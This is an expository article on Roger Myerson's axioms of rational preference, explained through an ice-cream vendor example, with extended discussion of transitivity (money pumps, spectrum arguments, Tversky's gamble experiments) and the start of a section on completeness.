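# Myerson's Axioms of Rational Preference

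## The setting: prizes, states, lotteries and the list of axioms

Myerson's axioms of rational preference are conditions on how a decision-maker ranks options with uncertain results. The economist Roger Myerson lists them in the first chapter of his textbook *Game Theory: Analysis of Conflict* (1991). He proves there that anyone whose preferences meet them acts as if maximizing expected utility. Such a person acts as if they had assigned a number to every outcome and a probability to every way the world might turn out, then picked the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what several people do, usually assume that players behave this way, and Myerson uses the axioms to justify that assumption.

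A small decision illustrates the parts of Myerson's model. Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, describe a market vendor who must decide whether to order 50 portions of ice cream for the next day. Each portion costs $1 and sells for $2. If the weather is good, the nearby school lets the children go to the market, and she sells everything and makes $50. If it is bad, she sells nothing and loses $50, because the ice cream will not keep. If she orders nothing, she neither gains nor loses.

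Myerson calls the possible final outcomes prizes. Here they are +$50, $0 and −$50, and they form a finite set X. A prize must include everything the decision-maker cares about. If the vendor would also hate to be seen with a van of melted ice cream, the description of the −$50 prize must include that. A state is a complete description of how the unknown part of the world may turn out. The states here are good weather and bad weather, and they form a finite set Ω.

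An option is a lottery, which is a function f that gives each prize x a probability f(x|t) in each state t. The probabilities within each state add up to 1. Ordering the ice cream is the lottery with f(+$50|good) = 1 and f(−$50|bad) = 1. Staying out of the ice-cream business is the lottery [$0], where [x] is Myerson's notation for receiving prize x for sure in every state.

Now suppose the wholesaler has one crate left, two vendors want it, and he tosses a fair coin to decide who gets it. The vendor who puts in an order faces a new lottery.

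| Lottery | If the weather is good | If the weather is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Order, f | +$50 for certain | −$50 for certain |
| Do not order, [$0] | $0 for certain | $0 for certain |
| Order, subject to the coin | +$50 or $0, probability 1/2 each | −$50 or $0, probability 1/2 each |

The lottery with the coin is a mixture of the other two, ½f + ½[$0]. In general, αf + (1−α)g is the lottery that gives prize x in state t with probability αf(x|t) + (1−α)g(x|t). Myerson illustrates this with an urn in which a share α of the balls are black and the rest are white. Someone draws a ball, and the decision-maker plays f if it is black and g if it is white.

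An event is any non-empty set of states, representing something the decision-maker might learn. For every event S, Myerson supposes that she would have a ranking of all the lotteries if she learned only that the true state is in S. He writes f ≽_S g when she would then consider f at least as good as g, f ≻_S g when she would consider it strictly better, and f ~_S g when she would be indifferent. The vendor prefers to order if she learns that tomorrow will be fine, and prefers [$0] if she learns that it will rain. Today she knows only that the state is in Ω, so her preference depends on how likely she thinks good weather is and how much she would mind losing $50.

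The model assumes that the vendor has preferences over a great many options. Even without coins, two states and three prizes allow nine options, and she can choose only two of them. One of the other seven pays her $50 when it rains and costs her $50 when the sun shines. In another of Schmeidler and Wakker's examples, which follows Savage's framework, three feasible acts generate 65,536 conceivable ones. When probabilities are allowed, as in Myerson's model, the set is infinite. Schmeidler and Wakker describe such assumptions as sometimes "heroic", but they point out that the vendor never has to list all the options. If she accepts that she could in principle extend her preferences to all of them in accordance with the axioms, she can simply judge the chance of good weather and the value of the three sums of money.

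### Roulette wheels and horse races

The vendor faces two sorts of uncertainty once the wholesaler brings out his coin. Everyone agrees that a fair coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads. Myerson uses the term objective unknowns for things with an obvious agreed probability, such as coin tosses, roulette spins and draws from an urn of known contents. A football result or next year's share prices are subjective unknowns, because two sensible people may look at the same facts and quote different odds without either making a mistake in arithmetic. The weather at the market is also a subjective unknown, unless the vendor adopts the forecaster's figure.

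Earlier theories mostly dealt with one sort of unknown at a time, objective or subjective. If all unknowns are objective, an option is a probability distribution over prizes, which is the special case of Myerson's lottery where Ω has a single state. If all are subjective, an option is a function from states to prizes, which is the special case where every f(x|t) is 0 or 1.

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann had combined known and unknown probabilities before Myerson, in 1963, using a roulette wheel for the known ones and a horse race for the unknown ones. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* presents their options as combinations of the two. One can picture such an option as a betting slip on a horse race that pays out in roulette tickets.

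Joining them lets us use the wheel to measure the vendor's probability of fine weather from her choices, without asking her for a number. We offer her a choice between a ticket that pays $50 if tomorrow is fine and a ticket that pays $50 if the wheel stops on a marked slot. If she prefers the weather ticket, we mark more slots until she is indifferent. The fraction of slots then marked is her probability of fine weather, provided that $50 is worth as much to her on a fine day as on a wet one.

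Leonard Savage, a statistician whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) is the classic treatment of subjective uncertainty, did not assume lotteries with known probabilities, so he had to measure probability using the states themselves. His condition of event continuity requires that whenever one option is strictly better than another, the states can be divided into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing the result on any one of them to any consequence leaves the preference unchanged. No finite set of states satisfies this condition. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, give the example of n equally likely states, which satisfies all of Savage's intuitive axioms but violates event continuity. Myerson can use an Ω with only two states, such as good and bad weather, because his lotteries already include every probability he needs.

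Myerson's notation assumes that the decision-maker does not care whether a lottery is resolved before or after the state is known, though this assumption is not on his list of axioms. Anscombe and Aumann originally allowed the roulette wheel to be spun before the horse race as well as after it, so they needed an explicit assumption of this indifference, which the lecture notes *Subjective Probability* set out. In Myerson's model, the formula for a mixture gives the same numbers whether the wholesaler tosses his coin tonight or after the weather is known, so both count as the same lottery. It also makes no difference whether he uses a coin or an urn with 50 black balls and 50 white. A vendor who wants to know by tonight whether to hire a freezer does care about the timing, and she would have to count it as part of the prize.

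### The list

Myerson's axioms apply to all lotteries e, f, g and h, all events S and T, and all weights α between 0 and 1, unless an axiom sets a narrower range. In plain terms:

- 1.1A, completeness: given any event, the decision-maker can rank any two lotteries, ties included.
- 1.1B, transitivity: if f is at least as good as g, and g at least as good as h, then f is at least as good as h.
- 1.2, relevance: if f and g give the same probabilities of prizes in every state in S, she is indifferent between them given S.
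- 1.3, monotonicity: if f is strictly better than h, a mixture of the two with more weight on f is strictly better than one with less.
- 1.4, continuity: if g ranks between f and h, some mixture of f and h is exactly as good as g.
- 1.5A, objective substitution: if e is at least as good as f, and g at least as good as h, then αe + (1−α)g is at least as good as αf + (1−α)h.
- 1.5B, strict objective substitution: if moreover e is strictly better than f, and α is above zero, the first mixture is strictly better.
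- 1.6A, subjective substitution: if f is at least as good as g given S, and also given T, and S and T have no state in common, then f is at least as good as g given "S or T".
- 1.6B, strict subjective substitution: the same, with "strictly better" in all three places.
- 1.7, interest: in every state, some prize is strictly better than some other prize.
- 1.8, state neutrality: the decision-maker ranks objective gambles in the same way in every state.

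State neutrality is an optional axiom. Myerson proves his expected-utility theorem without it, and adding it makes the value of a prize independent of the state.

Most of the axioms apply to one ranking at a time. But there is a separate ranking for every event, so the vendor has three rankings and someone considering ten states has 1,023. Completeness and transitivity allow the vendor's preferences given "rain" to be unrelated to her preferences given "rain or snow". Battigalli and Veronesi (1996), in *A Note on Stochastic Independence without Savage-Null Events*, call the axioms that link the rankings "glue axioms": relevance, subjective substitution and state neutrality.

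Myerson says that some of his axioms are redundant, and it is easy to show that monotonicity is one of them. Suppose f ≻_S h. The mixtures 0.7f + 0.3h and 0.4f + 0.6h both contain 0.4 of f and 0.3 of h. The remaining 0.3 is f in the first mixture and h in the second, so strict objective substitution already implies that the first is better. The same argument works for any two weights. Battigalli and Veronesi drop monotonicity from their restatement and report that their list is equivalent to his. The redundancy doesn't affect the theorem, but it means that anyone who rejects monotonicity has to reject another axiom on the list as well.

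### Where the axioms come from

Expected utility is much older than any axioms for it. Daniel Bernoulli proposed it in 1738 to deal with a game in which a coin is tossed until it first lands heads. The player receives 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The average winnings are infinite, yet people would pay only a few dollars to play. Bernoulli suggested that people value money by its logarithm, which makes the game worth $4.

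Bernoulli gave no reason why anyone should average utilities. In an essay published posthumously in 1931, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey sketched how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences, though Schmeidler and Wakker note that he did not completely formalize the model. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied axioms for known probabilities in 1947, in an appendix to their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and Savage supplied axioms for subjective unknowns in 1954. Anscombe and Aumann followed in 1963 with their treatment of roulette and horse lotteries, and John Pratt, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer published an elementary exposition in 1964. Myerson draws on all of this work and says he borrowed his axioms. He had already worked through the material in a 1986 discussion paper, *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Decision Theory*.

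Because Myerson borrowed from earlier lists of axioms, his list can be matched with them. In the table, NM1 to NM3 are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as Schmeidler and Wakker number them, P1 to P6 are Savage's postulates as given by Abdellaoui and Wakker, and A1 to A5 are the Anscombe–Aumann axioms in Battigalli and Veronesi's version.

| Myerson | von Neumann–Morgenstern | Savage | Anscombe–Aumann |
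|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1A completeness | NM1 | P1 | A1 |
| 1.1B transitivity | NM1 | P1 | A1 |
| 1.2 relevance | no states | true by definition of conditional preference | true by definition of conditional preference |
| 1.3 monotonicity | follows from NM1 and NM3 | no mixtures | follows from A1 and A2 |
| 1.4 continuity | NM2 | P6, a stronger condition on events | A4 |
| 1.5A/B objective substitution | NM3, independence | no mixtures | A2, independence |
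| 1.6A/B subjective substitution | no states | P2, the sure-thing principle | follows from A1 and A2 |
| 1.7 interest | none | P5, but only one strict preference overall | A3, but only one strict preference overall |
| 1.8 state neutrality | no states | P3 and P4 together, roughly | A5, but only for states that matter to the overall ranking |

Some of the axiom names have different meanings in other papers. Abdellaoui and Wakker call Savage's P3 "monotonicity", and Siniscalchi (2026), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, uses the same word for the matching Anscombe–Aumann axiom. Under both axioms, replacing the consequence on one event with a better one improves the whole act, provided the event matters. Myerson's monotonicity concerns shifting probability from a worse lottery to a better one.

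The largest difference is in the rows for relevance and subjective substitution. Savage starts from one ranking, which the decision-maker holds before learning anything, and defines the rest from it. He defines f as better than g given S if f is better than g overall once the two are made to agree outside S, which makes relevance trivial. In the Anscombe–Aumann framework, as Siniscalchi remarks, the independence axiom also yields the sure-thing principle, so reasoning by cases needs no separate axiom. Myerson takes the rankings for all events as given, so he needs axioms for properties that others get from definitions or theorems.

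This lets Myerson's model handle preferences given events of probability zero. Suppose the vendor is certain that it will not snow in July. For Savage, two plans that differ only in what she does if it snows are then equally good, so his definition leaves her indifferent among all lotteries given snow. In Myerson's model, she can assign snow a probability of zero and still prefer some lotteries to others given snow. Game theorists need this because an equilibrium often depends on what a player would believe and do at a point that is never reached in that equilibrium. Battigalli and Veronesi give this as the motive for keeping conditional probabilities on events of probability zero.

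Researchers still study this problem. Siniscalchi gives the example of a carmaker in the early 2000s that is virtually certain neither batteries nor fuel cells will prove viable, but must still plan for what to do if battery research unexpectedly succeeds. Like Savage, he keeps a single overall ranking, but to do so he weakens continuity and part of the ordering axiom.

### What it means to accept an axiom

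A representation theorem is a proof that preferences satisfy certain axioms exactly when some numerical formula reproduces those preferences. For Myerson's full list, including state neutrality, the formula is expected utility. Given S, the value of f is the sum, over the states t in S, of p(t|S) times Σₓ f(x|t)u(x), where p(t|S) is the decision-maker's probability for t once she knows that S is true and u(x) is her utility for prize x. If the vendor's utilities are 1 for +$50, 0.6 for $0 and 0 for −$50, and p is her probability of good weather, then ordering has expected utility p, and she orders when p exceeds 0.6. If she maximized expected money instead, she would order when p exceeded 0.5. If her choices obey the axioms, the theorem guarantees that some probabilities p and utilities u would reproduce them, whether or not she ever does this calculation.

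Experiments can test whether people obey the axioms, which is a different question from whether they ought to. Schmeidler and Wakker report that when researchers ask people to choose between lotteries, the answers violate most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. This is strong evidence against the axioms as a description of how people choose, but weaker evidence against them as a standard of rationality, since people can make mistakes in reasoning. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had offered the theory as advice to players of zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

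Many writers connect the two questions with the idea that people who break the axioms have made errors that they would want to correct and could. Sugden (2020) examines this idea. It is a claim about people, and it can be false. If someone sees exactly which axiom her choices violate, understands the argument for that axiom and still sticks to her choices, calling those choices errors assumes what the argument was supposed to establish.

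An economist may also adopt an axiom as a modelling assumption, without claiming that everybody does or should satisfy it. Much of the theory of insurance and investment uses expected utility in this way, and no one measures the utilities of particular policyholders. Myerson's defence of assuming rational players is partly of this kind. He argues that a theory that assumes people are systematically fooled tends to stop working once they understand their situation better. This is a reason to expect the axioms to hold roughly among experienced people with something at stake, but it doesn't support the stronger view that a single violation is irrational.

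Using the axioms for modelling also has a weakness. Binmore (2017) warns that arguing from definitions and axioms to theorems keeps people from considering what the formalism leaves out, and stresses that Savage meant his theory only for "small worlds", where the decision-maker can foresee what might happen. Even in a world as small as the ice-cream stall, X and Ω must contain everything that matters, and the vendor must have thought of it, before the first axiom applies.

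## Transitivity: preferences that do not run in circles

Myerson's axiom 1.1B is that if f ≽_S g and g ≽_S h, then f ≽_S h. It applies separately to each of the ice-cream vendor's three rankings. It only concerns her preferences at one time, so she can change her mind between Monday and Friday.

Myerson states the axiom for "at least as good as", and it implies that strict preference and indifference are also transitive. Strict preference, f ≻ g, means that f ≽ g holds and g ≽ f does not. Indifference, f ~ g, means that both hold. Suppose f ≻ g and g ≻ h. The axiom gives f ≽ h. If h ≽ f also held, combining it with f ≽ g would give h ≽ g, which contradicts g ≻ h. So f ≻ h. Applying the axiom once in each direction shows that indifference is transitive. Strict preference also follows in the mixed cases. For example, if f ~ g and g ≻ h, then f ≻ h.

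The best-known violation is a cycle of strict preferences, such as A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. The axiom also rules out some preferences that contain no such cycle. If A ~ B, B ~ C and A ≻ C, then C ≽ B and B ≽ A, so the axiom requires C ≽ A, which contradicts A ≻ C. The preferences A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ~ C also violate the axiom.

Expected utility needs transitivity because it ranks lotteries by assigning each one a number, and a ranking by numbers cannot contain a cycle. When there are finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are also enough to construct a numerical scale that represents the preferences. Each option's score is the number of options, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as every option that y is at least as good as, so x scores at least as high. If x ≻ y, then x scores strictly higher, because its count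 also includes x itself, which y's count does not.

Someone can have a clear reason for each of her preferences and still have preferences that run in a circle. Suppose she always prefers the lottery more likely to pay the larger sum, and she compares three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes: A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. If each is drawn separately, A pays more than B with probability 5/9, B pays more than C with probability 5/9, and C pays more than A with probability 5/9. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Her preferences are easy to understand, which counts against the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that transitivity is part of what "prefer" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, he made a comparison with length, where it would be unclear what measuring with numbers meant if "longer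 than" were not transitive.

Her difficulty comes when she has to choose among all three at once, because she prefers another option to whichever one she picks. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory*, develops a theory without transitivity that can handle this case. Instead of assigning a number to each lottery, it uses a function φ(f, g) of two lotteries, which is positive when f is preferred to g and changes sign when the lotteries are swapped. If φ equals 1 for each of the three preferences in a cycle and is linear in probabilities, then a lottery that gives A, B and C one chance in three each has φ = 0 against all of them. She can choose that lottery without preferring any other option. Since a coherent theory of choice can allow cycles, anyone arguing against them has to show what is wrong with having them.

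### The money pump

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells an example that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. A dean has three contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A because C pays $1,000 more, which is a lot of money. She holds contract A, and the dean charges $1 for each exchange.

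| Exchange | Why she accepts | Contract she then holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | $1,000 more pay | C | $1 |
| C for B | more prestige for $500 less | B | $2 |
| B for A | more prestige for $500 less | A | $3 |

She has the contract she started with and is $3 poorer, and the dean can repeat the process. Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument as one showing that agents who break some requirement, but are otherwise rational, would in some possible situation give up money, or something else they care about, for what they could have kept for free. They would do this even though they knew in advance what decisions they faced.

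The pump only works if she will pay something for each exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this assumes the contracts can be combined with money and that, however much she has already paid, each improvement is still worth some sum to her. Neither assumption is far-fetched when the sums are small. Few people will ever meet such a dean, but Gustafsson does not think that matters, because in his view someone's rationality cannot depend on whom she happens to meet. The argument is therefore about the structure of her preferences, and it is much weaker as a prediction that people with cyclic preferences will lose all their money.

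### An agent who sees it coming

So far the candidate has treated each offer as the last. If she knows that the three exchanges will leave her with A and $3 less, she can refuse the first. She can do even better with backward induction, which means working out her last decision first and reasoning back from there. She would accept the third offer and pay for A, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $3 less. She prefers C with $1 less, so she would refuse the second. She can therefore accept the first offer, paying $1 for C, which she prefers to A, and stop there. The pump fails because she has paid only for something she wanted.

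Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that works on someone who reasons in this way. The dean makes up to three offers, repeating any that she refuses, and charges only for the exchange that returns her to A. Suppose she takes C at the first offer. If she then takes B, she will finally pay for A. If she refuses B, he will offer it again and she will take it. She prefers A less the payment to B, so she will take B and then pay for A. If she instead refuses the first offer, by the same reasoning she will end with B. Her first choice is therefore between ending with A less the payment and ending with B, so she takes C and ends up paying to return to A.

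The weak point of this pump is that, to work out what happens after a refusal, she must assume she would go on choosing rationally even in positions she could only have reached by a mistake, and it is unclear why she should trust her own judgement there. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by asking for the money at the start. The dean announces three offers. She can keep A and pay him $1 to go away. If she refuses, he will offer B in exchange for A. If she refuses that, he will offer C in exchange for A and then leave.

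If she reached the last offer, she would take C. Refusing B would therefore mean getting C, and she would take B because she prefers it to C. Refusing to pay at the start would then mean getting B, so she pays if she prefers A to B by more than $1, even though she could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

She faces no further offers once she pays, so this argument does not rely on what she would do after a mistake. Suppose she could reach the offer of C without making a mistake. She would then take C, so by refusing B she would have chosen C over B, which is a mistake given her preferences. She therefore cannot reach the offer of C without a mistake. If she could reach the offer of B without a mistake, she would have to take B, so refusing to pay would amount to choosing B over A less $1, which is also a mistake. Gustafsson extends the money pump to cycles of any length. In another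 version, she pays over $1,000,000, provided that adding the same small amount of money to every option does not change her preferences.

One can object that paying the dollar is sensible, given what she expects to do next. Gustafsson agrees, but he is criticising the preferences that put her in this position. He notes that she cannot count on herself to keep A because those preferences are cyclic.

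### Sticking to a plan

The candidate might also escape by being resolute, which means planning to refuse all three offers and doing so, even though at the last one she would rather have C than A. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but he denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks an action's rationality depends on its own local circumstances. Gustafsson goes further and thinks it irrational for her to turn down C if she prefers it, all things considered, when the last offer arrives. If making the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer wants C, she has escaped by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is the response the argument is meant to support.

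His reply depends on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the problem that can still be reached from it. The unsigned blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this principle because doing well in some decision problems requires taking into account what would have happened in other branches. Anyone who also rejects it can keep cyclic preferences and avoid the pump, but she has to act against her preference at the last offer.

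Describing the options more finely can also remove an apparent cycle. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. The person explains that staying at home would make him a coward if he turned down mountaineering to do it, but not if he turned down Rome. Staying at home is therefore two different options, and he can rank the resulting four options without a cycle. This fits Myerson's rule that a prize must include everything the decision-maker cares about. Similarly, the blog post describes someone who keeps paying to be moved from city to city in a circle, and who may value the journey itself.

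However, if we may always split one option into two, no choices can violate transitivity. The candidate could say that she dislikes "A less $1, when I could have had A", and count this as a different option from plain "A less $1". Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks a person may reasonably care about cowardice, but that it is irrational to care for its own sake about having been pumped, since the chance to keep A for nothing is already gone. This is a judgement about what people may reasonably want, which the axiom cannot supply, so transitivity rules out choices only once we have decided which differences between prizes count.

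### Violations without a cycle

The money pump does not directly work on someone with A ~ B, B ~ C and A ≻ C, because she would not pay to swap two things she likes equally. Gustafsson turns her indifferences into strict preferences by subtracting small amounts of money. Suppose she would pay $3 to have A instead of C. Then she prefers A with $2 less to C. Since she likes B as much as A, she should prefer B with $1 less to A with $2 less. Since she likes C as much as B, she should prefer C to B with $1 less. This gives the cycle C ≻ B−$1 ≻ A−$2 ≻ C, which the dean can exploit with the pump.

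The step assumes that a dollar is enough to break a tie. But someone equally happy with a free trip to Austin or to Boston might still be equally happy with either if Boston cost a dollar. Gustafsson replies that such a tie is as insensitive to small changes as a failure to compare the options at all, and that a money pump designed for incomplete preferences also works against this kind of tie.

In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from Schumm, indifference between Christmas ornaments leads to a cycle of preferences, with no money involved. A buyer compares three boxes, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the red ball in box 1 to the one in box 2, but likes the red ball in box 3 as much as either. She prefers the green ball in box 2 to the one in box 3, but likes the green ball in box 1 as much as either. She prefers the blue ball in box 3 to the one in box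 1, but likes the blue ball in box 2 as much as either. When she compares any two boxes, she has a preference about one color and is indifferent about the other two, so she prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1.

Schumm offered this as a case where cyclic preferences seem reasonable, but the comparisons within each colour already break the axiom, since they consist of two ties and one strict preference. Gustafsson uses the same arrangement to argue for transitivity, with events in place of colours. He relies on a principle, close to Myerson's subjective substitution, that a gamble is better overall if it is at least as good in every event and better in one that may happen. Anyone who accepts that principle and thinks cycles are irrational must also consider intransitive indifference irrational.

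### Sugar, pain and long chains

The classic argument for intransitive indifference uses cups of coffee, and the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce gave a well-known version in 1956. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, there are 1,000 cups containing from 0 to 999 grains of sugar, each with one grain more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference a single grain makes, so the drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups. But she prefers the cup with no sugar to the one with 999 grains. Luce called this kind of preference structure a semiorder. In its simplest numerical form, x is preferred to y only if u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than a fixed threshold, which makes strict preference transitive but not indifference.

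The main reply is that failing to taste a difference between two cups is a poor reason for treating them as equally good. Gustafsson notes that a drinker can tell neighbouring cups apart indirectly. With lumps in place of grains, a cup with one lump tastes different from a cup with three, but a cup with two does not, so the drinker can distinguish one lump from two by comparing each cup with the three-lump cup. A drinker who wants less sugar can use such comparisons or count the grains. The semiorder still describes well what people notice, but this does not mean that someone who knows the amounts should be indifferent.

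In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn gave an example with higher stakes, in which a man wears a pain-inducing device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may advance it by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it back. Each increase in pain is negligible, so he always prefers to take the money. Although he preferred every step, he ends up with $10 million and in such pain that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0.

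The same reply applies, with a little arithmetic. Suppose the man rates his pain many times at each setting, on a scale from 0 to 100. If his average rating rises from 0 to 100 over 1,000 steps, at least one step must raise it by a tenth of a point or more, even if he never notices the change at the time. And if all the pain outweighs all the money, some step must add more pain than its $10,000 is worth, as long as the harms and benefits add up. Someone who accepts Quinn's description will dispute that condition. Quinn himself did not revise the man's preferences but changed the theory of choice, so that the man should settle on a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it. This is resolute choice again, and it faces the same difficulty when the next $10,000 is offered.

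Larry Temkin (1996) and Stuart Rachels (1998) used chains of this kind to argue that "better than" is itself not transitive. Their spectrum arguments start with something like two years of torture. It seems better to suffer a pain than a slightly milder one that lasts several times as long. So two years of torture is better than ten years of something a little milder, which is better than fifty years of something milder again, and so on until we reach an immensely long life with the discomfort of a mosquito bite. But surely the mosquito bite is better than the torture. Each step is easy to notice, so the reply about undetectable differences doesn't work here. Temkin explains this by saying that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration matters most when comparing similar pains, while intensity matters most when comparing torture with an itch.

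Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve answered in 2003 by comparing the argument to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles runs endless stages without catching the tortoise. To illustrate, let the badness of a pain of intensity i that lasts t years be i × t/(1+t). Two years at intensity 100 have a badness of 66.7. Ten years at 90 are worse, at 81.8, and fifty years at 85 are worse again, at 83.3. For every pain there is a milder, longer one that is worse. But t/(1+t) is always less than 1, so a pain of intensity below 66.7 can never be as bad as the original two years, however long it lasts. The drops in intensity therefore have to get smaller and smaller, and the chain never reaches the mosquito bite.

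To close this gap, the defender of the spectrum argument needs steps of a fixed size, for instance 5% milder and five times as long. About 90 such steps take the intensity from 100 down to 1, and the final pain then lasts more than 10^63 years. A believer in transitivity has to reject one of the 90 comparisons or accept that the mild pain is worse, and both options are uncomfortable. But our inability to say which comparison fails is only weak evidence that none does. We also cannot say which grain turns a few grains into a heap, though enough grains do make one. Judgements about durations like 10^63 years are also hard to trust.

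### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky ran the most influential experiment on whether people have intransitive preferences, reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He set out to produce cycles with five gambles, each of which paid a sum of money with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Probability of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
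| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the payoffs as numbers but showed the probabilities only as the black part of a disc. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and pick the larger payoff, so they would prefer a to b, b to c, and so on. But the difference in probability between a and e is too large to ignore, so they would prefer e to a.

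To find people who chose in this way, Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices in a preliminary session fitted the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. People do not choose the same way every time, so he counted a student as preferring x to y if the student chose x more than half the time. By this measure, six of the eight violated transitivity, and the violations were statistically significant in his tests for five of them. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

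Another student said he chose the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. Tversky asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, and the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it. They had broken the axiom without noticing and did not defend doing so, so their choices give little support to the view that cycles are reasonable.

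### Cycles or changes of mind?

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, the psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) dispute that these choices show cycles. They describe an academic adviser who lets her student propose two meeting places and always picks the nearer one. She teaches in a different building each day, so she ranks the places ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Over the term, she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Her majority choices form a cycle, but her preferences are transitive on every day. She satisfies Myerson's axiom because it applies to preferences at one time.

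Changing preferences still cannot produce every pattern of choices. If someone has a strict transitive order at each moment, and P(x,y) is how often she chooses x over y, then P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) is at most 1. The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. A second adviser, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%, has no majority cycle and would pass Tversky's measure, which the first adviser would fail. But her total is 1.1, so no mixture of transitive orders can produce her choices.

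Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data. Six of his eight students violated the inequalities, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. They also cite a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, who kept Tversky's measure but corrected his statistics, and found one significant violation instead of five. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using payoffs adjusted to 2007 dollars. They added a set of gambles with equal expected values and another with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Each student again faced every pair 20 times. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, only two violated the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same student.

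This undermines Tversky's evidence for cycles, though it does not prove that his students had none. In simulations, Regenwetter and colleagues' test detected 76.6% of 1,000 randomly selected alternatives to their model, but that average may not apply to the rule that Tversky's student described. They accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data. A 2005 Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson favoured Tversky's conclusion, but it did not test Regenwetter and colleagues' model.

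Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, note that early replications of Tversky's gamble experiments supported him, while more recent work casts doubt on his evidence. They review six replications and fit a model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time, weigh the difference in payoff against the difference in probability, and add up the results. This process can produce transitive or intransitive preferences, depending on how people treat small differences, so it could account for both kinds of result.

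Pogrebna and Butler (2018), in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*, reported predictable cycles in choices between lotteries like the $2, $4 or $9 example above, in which each option is likely to pay more than the next. Such lotteries are a promising place to look for cycles because someone who always prefers the option likely to pay more will have cyclic preferences even if she never changes her mind.

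## Completeness: whether every pair of options can be ranked

The arguments about cycles assumed that a person either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Myerson's axiom 1.1A, completeness, requires this. For any lotteries f and g and any event S, f ≽_S g or g ≽_S f. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume complete preferences, so if completeness fails, those arguments need repair too.

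Suppose the ice-cream vendor can rent one of three pitches. She scores each from 0 to 10 for takings and for how pleasant it is to work there, but she has no settled view of how to weigh takings against pleasantness. She considers one pitch at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on both scales.

| Pitch | Takings | Pleasantness |
|---|---|---|
| A, by the bus station | 10 | 2 |
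| A−, by the bus station, next to the bins | 9 | 1 |
| B, in the park | 2 | 10 |

She prefers A to A−, which is worse on both scales, but she cannot rank B against either of them. Her preferences are transitive but not complete.

The small-improvement test shows that she is not indifferent between B and the other two. If she were indifferent between A− and B, any improvement to A− would make her prefer it to B, because A ≻ A− and A− ~ B together imply A ≻ B. But improving A− to A doesn't settle her choice, so A− and B are incomparable for her. She is indifferent between two $10 notes, by contrast, and adding a cent to either would settle her choice.

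The test relies on transitivity, so the coffee drinker who cannot taste a single grain of sugar would also seem to have incomparable options. Larger improvements distinguish the two cases. Enough sugar always settles the drinker's choice, but the vendor cannot rank a pitch that scores 2 for pleasantness against B, whether it scores 3 or 10 for takings.

A single utility number for each pitch cannot describe her preferences. A must have a higher number than A−, so B's number must differ from at least one of theirs. B would then rank above or below that pitch, but she ranks B against neither.

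### Having to choose anyway

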